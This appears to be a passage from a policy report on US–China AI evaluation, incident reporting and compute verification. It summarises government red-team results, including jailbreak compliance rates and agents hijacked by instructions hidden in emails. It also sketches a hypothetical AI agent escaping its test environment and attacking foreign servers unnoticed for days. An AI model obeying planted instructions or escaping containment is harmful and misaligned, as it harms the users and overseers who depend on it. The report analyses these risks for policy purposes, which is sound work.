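Some hacking tests avoid part of this problem by using flaws that have already been patched. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in software that runs inside the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then asks for the most powerful attack the model can build. Publishing the test gives attackers little help against anyone who keeps their browser up to date. A test built on unpatched flaws would be more realistic, but anyone who saw the questions could exploit the flaws.

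Testers also find weaknesses in the models. CAISI has a system that automatically searches for ways to hijack a particular model, for example by hiding instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. The institute reports how often these attacks worked on GLM-5.2 but does not publish the attacks. It could send them to Z.ai, which could then train the model to resist them. A government could also keep them and use them against organisations that run GLM-5.2. CAISI's report gives no sign that anyone has done this, but Z.ai would find it very hard to check.

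### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first big evaluation of Chinese models came in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task.

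Besides safety, the institute's duties included assessing the state of international AI competition, and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "American AI dominates". Measuring a rival's progress was an official aim, so these tests were not collateral collection. But a Chinese developer who read Lutnick's statement would have little reason to volunteer for a more intrusive test.

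In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time. The following April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which were not public. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 matched American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's results suggested that it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

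The closed benchmarks help explain the difference. On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks on which its model did well, or the model's training data may have included some of the public questions. Either way, CAISI had good reason to keep its questions secret, but DeepSeek can't check a score on a test it has never seen.

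CAISI took steps that make its results more believable. It committed to its benchmarks beforehand and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also published a result that favoured DeepSeek, whose model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

To combine the scores, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model answers correctly is

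p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and question difficulties that best fit all the results, and puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a question that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. A rating like this reveals none of the questions, but it could help American officials judge their export controls, as a chip register could.

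When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the lag was shorter. The model, which Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests but none of the ten longer tasks that involved building an attack. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

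The best argument for such tests is probably that they give warning. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes UK AISI's conclusion that cyber defenders have "a short window to prepare" before the hacking abilities of the best closed models may become available without the same safeguards. A bank can use that time to fix its systems, which is useful regardless of one's views on competition with China.

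CAISI did not need Z.ai's or DeepSeek's consent to test their models, because both companies had published their weights. But the House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing new weights, American testers would have to ask for access or send their test questions to Chinese computers.

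### Joint tests

A test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the form of access matters. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their hacking tests, citing the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They may not have wanted to send private questions to computers they did not control, but a technical limit would explain the decision equally well. They do not say whether Moonshot agreed to the tests.

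Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21 percent two weeks earlier, so small gaps between these scores call for some caution. Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. Its overall hacking rating was less certain than other models' because it was based on this benchmark alone.

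The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a real company would usually be harder to attack.

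Outsiders used these results to guess how Moonshot had trained the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that copying from other models might explain the gap. This is a reasonable guess, but a shortage of chips could also make a model weaker at the hardest tasks.

Tests before a model's release are different because the developer has to cooperate. In December 2024, UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had to let both institutes use before its release. This was a cross-border test for the British institute, but the model came from an allied country, so OpenAI had less reason to worry about where the findings would go.

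Government institutes from several countries also work together in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Bucknall and colleagues report that a pilot exercise used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company). The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and, according to NIST, has published a list of key practices and open questions on measuring AI.

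Platforms like these let countries run tests the same way without showing each other the questions. Bucknall and colleagues think sharing the platforms probably reveals nothing sensitive. Researchers are also working on secure test environments that keep the questions private.

The United States and China do not appear to have tested a model jointly. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not mention a Chinese partner. Bucknall and colleagues' survey of official cooperation up to early 2025 includes talks and a statement on nuclear weapons but no joint test. A private joint test might have left no public trace.

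### Copying a model by questioning it

Ordinary access to a model can reveal much more than how it behaves. In April 2026 the White House accused China of running industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models through distillation. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* describes this as querying a model tens of thousands of times to mimic its behaviour.

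A single answer is of little use, but someone who asks 50,000 difficult questions and keeps the answers, each about 1,000 words long, has 50 million words of worked solutions. Another developer could train a model on them without paying for the research that made the first model good. That developer may get a cheaper model that behaves similarly on the kinds of questions asked, though not the original model's weights.

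American companies and officials have made this accusation many times. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as having reported distillation attacks. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026), who works at the same institute, quoted a 2025 House committee report that found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had created R1, the model that made it famous, by unlawfully distilling OpenAI's models. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) announced a further investigation that covered distillation.

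The House Homeland Security Committee reports that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Its report has a classified annex, so the public may not have seen all the evidence.

All these accusers are American, and the companies among them would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. But a company can see the traffic on its own service, so reports from four companies are fairly good evidence that somebody was collecting answers on a large scale. How much the answers helped is harder for outsiders to show, because they rarely know what else went into a model's training. Despite this uncertainty, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill in April 2026 to identify, punish and deter this kind of copying, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

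A legitimate foreign tester can look much like someone copying the model. In CAISI's version of ExploitBench, a model can send up to 300 messages on each of 41 tasks, so a single run could produce 12,300 messages. A few benchmarks of that size would reach the tens of thousands of queries in MeriTalk's definition. The tester would then have a detailed record of a strong model solving hard problems, which is also good material for training another model.

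The tester needs those records to check the scoring, while the developer has reason to want them deleted. A foreign tester could perhaps work at the developer's site and take home only the scores, but then the developer would see all the questions.

### What rivals could study together

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers from universities and policy institutes, considered which kinds of AI safety research rivals could share. They used four criteria:

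- **Capability:** the research might make AI more powerful everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- **Relative advantage:** a rival might use the work to catch up or pull ahead.
- **Secrets:** a partner might learn sensitive things about related technology, such as how a country protects its networks.
- **Sabotage:** a partner might hide a backdoor, or secret way in, in shared software, or misuse shared computers.

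They applied these to four areas of research and judged two easier to share. One was protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, which mostly record what everyone already knows. The main risk they saw was that governments might push for standards that favour their own companies.

The other was research into verification, which checks a claim someone has already made, such as how much compute a training run used. Verification is less likely than open-ended testing to uncover new abilities. But a partner could build a flaw into the verification tools that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and rewarding anyone who finds such a flaw.

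They thought shared infrastructure was riskier because a partner could also use a computing centre for safety research to train a dangerous model, though the other partners would notice this more easily on a shared system. They saw evaluations as the other difficult area because these can involve elicitation methods, secret knowledge and special access to each side's models and test systems.

Bucknall and colleagues' favourable verdict on verification applies only to research, and they acknowledge that inspecting data centres could expose secrets. Their ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they did not try to weigh the benefits of cooperation.

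Differences within an area may matter more than differences between areas. Rivals could easily share a test of whether models give false or biased answers, but a test of whether models can attack a power grid might be too sensitive to share even with close allies. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals concentrate on the less sensitive subjects. That is good advice for building trust, but a treaty on dangerous AI would need the more sensitive tests.

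Rivals have occasionally shared safety technology for nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a weapon without authorization. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A test of whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon is harder to explain safely, because the questions may contain dangerous information.

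### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at which governments and companies agreed a declaration known as the Paris Call. In its text, given in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and where consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". The promise gives foreign governments no right to test anything, and a developer could probably keep it by hiring a firm from its own country.

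The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The declaration particularly emphasizes hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Governments are most likely to call their findings on these subjects sensitive, so the repository may contain less about them than about other risks.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the first list of signatories, with six governments and ten companies. The Dutch version, dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, one of the companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. OpenAI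 and Anthropic signed, but no Chinese developer appears on either list.

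## What US–China AI talks and visits reveal about researchers and plans

Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call, but by then they had started official AI talks with each other. These talks involve no inspections, so each government learns only from what the other's officials say, what they ask and whom they bring.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while China's foreign ministry brought the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator in support. Washington seems to have treated the talks mainly as a way to manage a security risk, while Beijing also wanted to steady the wider relationship.

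The two governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years. Xiao (2026) calls this remarkable given how fast AI was developing, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

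Trade officials ran the next meeting, on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He told reporters it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency". Greer said that export controls on AI chips, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen, were not up for discussion.

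Within a week the two leaders had announced a deal. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), schedules the exchange "by November 2026" and replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The Chinese text does not define one either.

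The leaders probably agreed to have a channel before anyone had worked out how to run it. A week later, the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the system as something Washington would propose. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

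*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account includes no way of checking that promise, so the two sides probably revealed no secrets by making it.

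It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November, after the leaders had gone home, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") still gave November as the date for the next round.

### Talks as a source of intelligence

Some Americans defend the talks partly as a way to gather intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. In July 2026 she told an Asia Society audience in San Francisco that talking was "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She asked whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

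A government that overestimates its rival's AI programme may race harder than it needs to, so learning where that programme is going can make both countries safer. But only one side benefits from learning how to exploit the rival's vulnerabilities. Chu's remarks show an experienced former official counting intelligence among the benefits of dialogue, as Thomas Gates did in private about test-ban inspections in 1959. They do not show that American delegates have collected any, because she was making a public case for dialogue and had left her Beijing post 16 years before she made them. A Chinese delegate who read her remarks would still have a reason to say less.

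A milder Chinese commentary from the autumn, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI talks will discuss"), comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. It argues that both governments need to know the facts immediately when a model escapes control, and that without incident reports nobody can build up the record of cases needed to understand how the risks are changing. This is a sound safety argument, but a record of a rival's AI failures would also be very useful to an intelligence service.

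### What an incident report would give away

The incident channel could reveal more than the talks. Because it does not check compliance with an agreement, the closest thing to compliance information is what the recipient needs to protect itself, which might include a statement that the attack was an accident, a list of the systems in danger and advice on stopping the attack. Anything else the channel reveals is collateral information.

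Suppose an AI agent at a Chinese company gets out of its test environment on 1 March and starts breaking into foreign servers. The company notices on 7 March, when a cloud provider complains about the traffic, and tells its ministry on 9 March. Beijing alerts Washington on 12 March.

The Americans would learn from a full report which model had failed and that it was good at hacking. They would also learn that the company's monitoring had missed the agent for six days, and that a warning took five more days to reach Washington. If Beijing asked for help shutting down copies of the agent abroad, the Americans would know that Beijing could not do this alone. These details would be useful to anyone planning to steal or sabotage a Chinese model.

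A series of reports would reveal more. Suppose a country reports 30 incidents over several years. The developers' own monitors caught 20 of them and outsiders caught 15, with 5 caught by both. The monitors therefore caught a third of the incidents that outsiders found. If they also caught a third of all incidents, the true total was about 60, and about half went unnoticed.

Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. The method assumes that the two kinds of detection are independent, which is doubtful here because everyone is more likely to notice a dramatic incident. That would make 60 too low. A rival could still roughly estimate how much a country was missing about its own models, which the country itself might not have worked out.

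The country sending the report could also learn from the reply. If Beijing sent an alert and Washington responded within minutes by asking about the right server, Beijing would know that the Americans had already been watching it.

### Why reports may come late or say little

Some delay would be innocent, because investigators often don't know in the first few days what has happened. But a government might also wait until it had fixed the flaw, since describing an unfixed flaw tells the recipient how to exploit it. If the model belonged to a secret military project, even a one-line alert could reveal that the project existed. Companies may also delay, because an admission could lead to lawsuits or sanctions.

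Staying silent about an AI incident is also risky. Tsinghua CISS warns that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Suppose reporting an incident does a government 2 units of harm through lost secrets, while silence does it 10 if the rival traces the incident back. The government gains by reporting only if the chance of being traced is above 20 percent. It would probably report an attack on foreign networks but not a model's failed escape attempt inside a laboratory. Failed escapes could be the more useful warnings, because they happen before anyone gets hurt.

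Yuyuan Tantian wants firm rules on which incidents governments must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if one doesn't. To enforce such rules, each government would have to find out about incidents the other had hidden, probably through spies or intercepted messages. Washington also seems unlikely to agree to penalties. Bessent presented the alert system as a way to communicate rather than a treaty, and Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

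### Who attends and who stays at home

The officials at the September talks revealed little by attending, since their names and jobs were already public. But the Treasury led the American side in 2026, whereas security officials and diplomats had led it in 2024. From that change, Chinese analysts could reasonably conclude that Washington now saw AI partly as an economic matter.

Researchers are more exposed than officials. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the September talks that Washington intended to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. That would probably bring engineers into the meetings. If a delegation keeps consulting one engineer before answering, the other side learns who understands the model. Its intelligence service could try to recruit him the next time he travels, and its officials could consider sanctioning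 him.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that Washington might have one of them arrested as a bargaining chip, as they believed it had done with Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada detained at American request in 2018. People who still went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met, though there was no formal ban. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

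These reports are probably the best evidence that Chinese officials worry about secrets leaking through contact between experts. The debriefings suggest that they also see such contact as a way to learn others' secrets, much as Western governments did when they questioned UN inspectors in Bahrain. The restrictions were unrelated to any official transparency channel, because the two governments were not holding AI talks at the time.

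Starting in April 2025, a US defence law of December 2024 barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of American nuclear weapons laboratories, which also do AI research. The law allows waivers.

American and Chinese weapons laboratories were once much more open with each other. In the mid-1990s they ran an official exchange on guarding nuclear material and verifying arms control, which is a close precedent for a US–China programme on AI safety. Suspicion of spying helped to end the exchange after a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. There is little public evidence that any of the designs leaked through the exchange.

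Courts have convicted people of passing on or stealing technology in other settings:

- **A scientific visit:** Peter Lee, an American physicist, pleaded guilty in 1997 to revealing classified laser research to Chinese scientists while visiting China in 1985. He was not there for an arms control programme.
- **Jobs at American companies:** Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets from its self-driving car project. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had copied hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses for AI, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

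China accuses the United States of similar recruitment. In August 2023 its Ministry of State Security said it had caught a defence-industry employee, surnamed Zeng, and that the CIA had recruited him while he was studying in Italy. Outsiders cannot check the story, and the alleged recruitment did not involve an official channel either.

Ding's case suggests that an employee with access to company files can take far more than a delegate can at a meeting. It does not show that meetings are safe, because prosecutors can use logs to prove that files were copied but would struggle to prove that someone revealed too much in conversation.

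### What experts learn from each other

Supporters of talks and visits argue that they provide knowledge satellites cannot. An analyst can estimate a data centre's power from satellite images of its cooling towers, but cannot tell from them whether its engineers trust their own monitoring or who has authority to shut a model down. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have met before should find it easier to judge whether the other side is being honest when it sends a strange alert.

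Tsinghua CISS makes a similar case for unofficial meetings, where scholars and retired officers can keep discussing risks and crisis decisions and build a consensus that official talks can later use. Such meetings can also settle definitions, which Yuyuan Tantian puts first on its agenda because the two governments cannot coordinate if they disagree about what counts as a serious loss of control. Agreeing on a definition also reveals few secrets, because neither side has to say whether its own models have ever met that definition.

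The risk to individual researchers may be smaller than it seems because many are already named in published papers, including DeepSeek's technical reports. A recruiter would learn more from a delegation than from these papers about who understands unpublished work and whose judgement the government trusts. Those researchers could also best explain why a model failed, so Beijing has a reason to keep them at home and leave technical questions to trade officials.

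## Proving compliance while disclosing less

A government can keep an engineer out of meetings with foreigners, but once he attends one, it has little control over what they learn from him. Equipment is easier to control because a host can cover it, restrict the instruments inspectors bring, or let them use only a device that gives a yes-or-no result.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has detailed rules for managed access, because a chemical plant may hold valuable secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The host may then remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals that the treaty covers. It may also ask the inspectors to pick some of the buildings instead of entering them all. If one of 20 buildings hides a weapons laboratory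 and the inspectors pick 5, they have a 25 percent chance of entering it. A host that keeps something back must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts in another way.

Nobody knows how well these rules would work between hostile governments because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, no member has carried out a challenge inspection. Covers also protect only what inspectors don't need to see. An inspector deciding whether an object is a real nuclear warhead, or whether a training run broke a limit, needs evidence drawn from the secret information itself.

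### Matching two warheads

Arms control between Washington and Moscow focused on missiles and bombers rather than warheads, partly because a measurement good enough to identify a warhead may also show how it works. An information barrier is meant to prevent this by taking the measurement and reporting only a limited answer. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues describe one they built from simple electronics at MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

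The inspector compares the warhead with a "golden copy", an object that both sides already accept as genuine, perhaps because it came from a deployed weapon chosen at random. The test works like this:

1. The two governments agree in advance which neutrons to count, for how long, and how close two results must be to count as a match.
2. The host places a uranium foil of secret thickness in front of a neutron beam, with the golden copy behind it.
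3. A pulse of neutrons passes through both. Faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so their arrival times show their energies. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that arrive after about 56 microseconds, and the device counts those arriving between 54 and 58.
4. The device also counts neutrons arriving between 95 and 105 microseconds, where uranium has no such effect. This stops a host from faking the uranium with a material that absorbs neutrons of every energy. The device discards everything else.
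5. The inspector divides the first count rate by the second. More uranium-235 gives a lower ratio.
6. The host swaps the golden copy for the warhead, leaving the foil in place, and both sides watch the test again. If the ratios match, the inspector accepts the warhead.

The foil hides the warhead's contents. As a simplified example, suppose the foil lets through 50 percent of the relevant neutrons and the golden copy 74 percent, so the inspector sees 37 percent. He would see the same if the foil let through 74 percent and the golden copy 50, so he cannot work out either number. But if a second object behind the same foil also gives 37 percent, it must let through the same share as the first.

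A zero-knowledge proof, in cryptography, reveals nothing except that a claim is true. This test comes close, although in the example the inspector learns that the golden copy lets through at least 37 percent. The test also depends on the same foil staying in place. A host with a fake that lets through 90 percent could switch to a foil that lets through 41 percent and get the same result.

In the laboratory, Kowitt and colleagues used a plate of highly enriched uranium to represent the genuine object and a plate of depleted uranium to represent the fake. Their ratios were 0.372 and 0.482, about six standard deviations apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers used only data from the two days when their neutron generator was stable. They have not yet tested the device on plutonium, or on a fake with the right materials in the wrong shape. No state has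 ever verified the dismantlement of another state's warheads under a treaty.

### Checking the measuring device

With an information barrier, both sides must trust the device that measures the warhead. The host worries that the device secretly records the full measurement, and the inspecting side worries that the host has rigged it to show a passing result. A modern chip has millions of parts too small for X-rays to show, so neither side could rule out a hidden function.

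Kowitt and colleagues therefore used no software and about 500 ordinary components, large enough to X-ray or cut open. The raw signal passes through only 15 of them. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, which are easier to check than modern ones but still run programs that someone has to trust. Even simple parts can be tampered with at the factory or in transit, and Kowitt and colleagues leave the rules for checking them to future negotiators.

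Random selection can help the host catch hidden recorders. The inspecting side supplies n copies of the device, and the host picks two at random to use and takes apart the rest. If two copies contain a recorder, the chance that both escape detection is 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 percent with ten copies. But a spy might need only one altered copy, which would escape with probability 2/n, or 20 percent with ten copies. The host would need a hundred copies to bring that down to 2 percent.

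The host can also keep both devices and destroy them after use, so no hidden memory leaves the site. A hidden radio could still transmit during the test unless the room blocked its signal.

### Sealed files and a shared data centre

In AI, the secret is usually a file rather than an object. A 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes how a state might prove facts about its files without handing them over. It makes pessimistic assumptions, including that small data centres will matter and that a treaty may have to cover secret military work.

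The method begins with a cryptographic commitment. A computer turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the file changes the string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, so the host can hand over the string now, keep the file, and prove later that the file hasn't changed. If the file contains only something short, such as a chip count, the host must first add random characters. Otherwise a rival could try every possible number until one produced the same string.

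The host would later send the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and guarded together. A program there would confirm that the files matched the earlier strings, check them against the treaty's rules and report only the result. The inspecting side could bring its own tests and keep them secret from the host.

Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for such a data centre among the problems that still need research. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing but could after five years of serious effort.

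### What would produce the evidence

The neutral data centre can only check the files it receives, so something in the host's data centre has to show that those files match what the chips did.

The chips could sign records of their own work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that such chips could prove that a training run met agreed requirements without revealing its exact settings. The most sensitive data centres could have no outside connection and release only short statements of compliance. However, both governments would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Beijing might suspect that an American chip was built to spy, and Washington might suspect that a Huawei chip was built to sign false records. Harack and colleagues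 expect new features of this kind to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

Sealed tests are further along. Some processors have a secure enclave, an area whose contents the computer's owner cannot read. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the program inside, so an outsider can confirm which program is running. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that kept the model's weights and the test questions secret. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the parties could approve the code before the encrypted weights and questions entered Google's enclave, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

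This deals with much of the problem in cross-border evaluations, where either the tester reveals its questions or the developer reveals its model. But the enclave belonged to Google, and a tester from a rival state would worry about what the owner could do with physical control of the machine. Harack and colleagues want more research on whether enclaves can resist extremely sophisticated attacks. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the hardware's signature shows which code ran but not whether that code enforced the right limits on disclosure, so someone still has to read the code.

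Cryptographic proofs about a training run would require less trust in the hardware. The host computes a proof that the run followed certain steps, and the inspecting side can check it without repeating the run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that hides the training examples but can disclose rough totals when necessary, such as for export-controlled data. The proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) hides the weights, but the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) is public, and developers often treat that as a trade secret too.

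These proofs also take a lot of computation. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) cites a report that one system for proving a model's answers was thousands of times slower than running the model. If proving a 90-day training run took a thousand times as long as the run, the same chips would need almost 250 years.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a less demanding method, which makes a training record hard to forge but does not prove every calculation. The inspecting side would need a full copy of the model's starting state. This copy reveals little if training starts from random numbers, but a lot if it starts from an existing secret model. Neither method can rule out another run by the host on undeclared chips.

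Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about simple monitoring devices outside the AI chips, such as recorders on network cables. Older factories could make these, possibly with both governments involved, and with focused work they might be installed within months. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes combining network taps with a secure area for analysing what they record. Computers would repeat the same calculations and compare the results, so the two sides would not need a chip that both trusted. The inspecting side would learn whether the recorded work matched the declared work, but the recordings would stay in the secure area. Someone would also have to check the building for cables that bypassed the taps.

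This equipment is at the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own trial of network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has equipped racks of H100 servers with monitoring devices, which a government-funded team is trying to defeat. The team will publish its failures as well as its successes. Both trials use racks that hold dozens of chips each, whereas Huawei's Horinger site may hold more than 100,000 chips.

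On 24 November 2026, a group that included American and Chinese researchers published a joint paper on these methods, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary, and acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. The paper commits neither government to anything, but research that both countries trust could make joint design easier, and each would have less reason to suspect a device that its own engineers had helped to build.

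Shih and colleagues also examine how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. Making claims specific probably reduces disclosure more than any device does. Inspectors need much less information to confirm that a group of chips is serving customers and not training a model than to confirm that a company is not developing a dangerous system.

### Daley's feedback loop

Better tools may not end the argument about access. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Both could keep developing AI, and each would have less reason to fear a surprise.

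Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, expects even this agreement to run into a feedback loop. A host that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves the inspecting side less certain. Opponents of the agreement at home then use the uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and so increases the host's fear of spying. Improvements in AI speed up the loop because the same software that finds violations in limited data can also find secrets in it.

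The test-ban talks support part of his argument. Muffling a nuclear test in an underground cavity was possible, but how much this mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and insist that any remaining chance of cheating was too much.

However, the loop doesn't always continue until the agreement fails. The Americans and the Soviets settled their dispute over X-raying missiles at Votkinsk within weeks. The treaty was already in force and the inspectors were looking for a particular length, which probably helped. AI negotiators could similarly decide in advance how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to detect, and with what probability. Opponents could still attack those numbers before ratification, but they would find it harder to raise the standard after every inspection.

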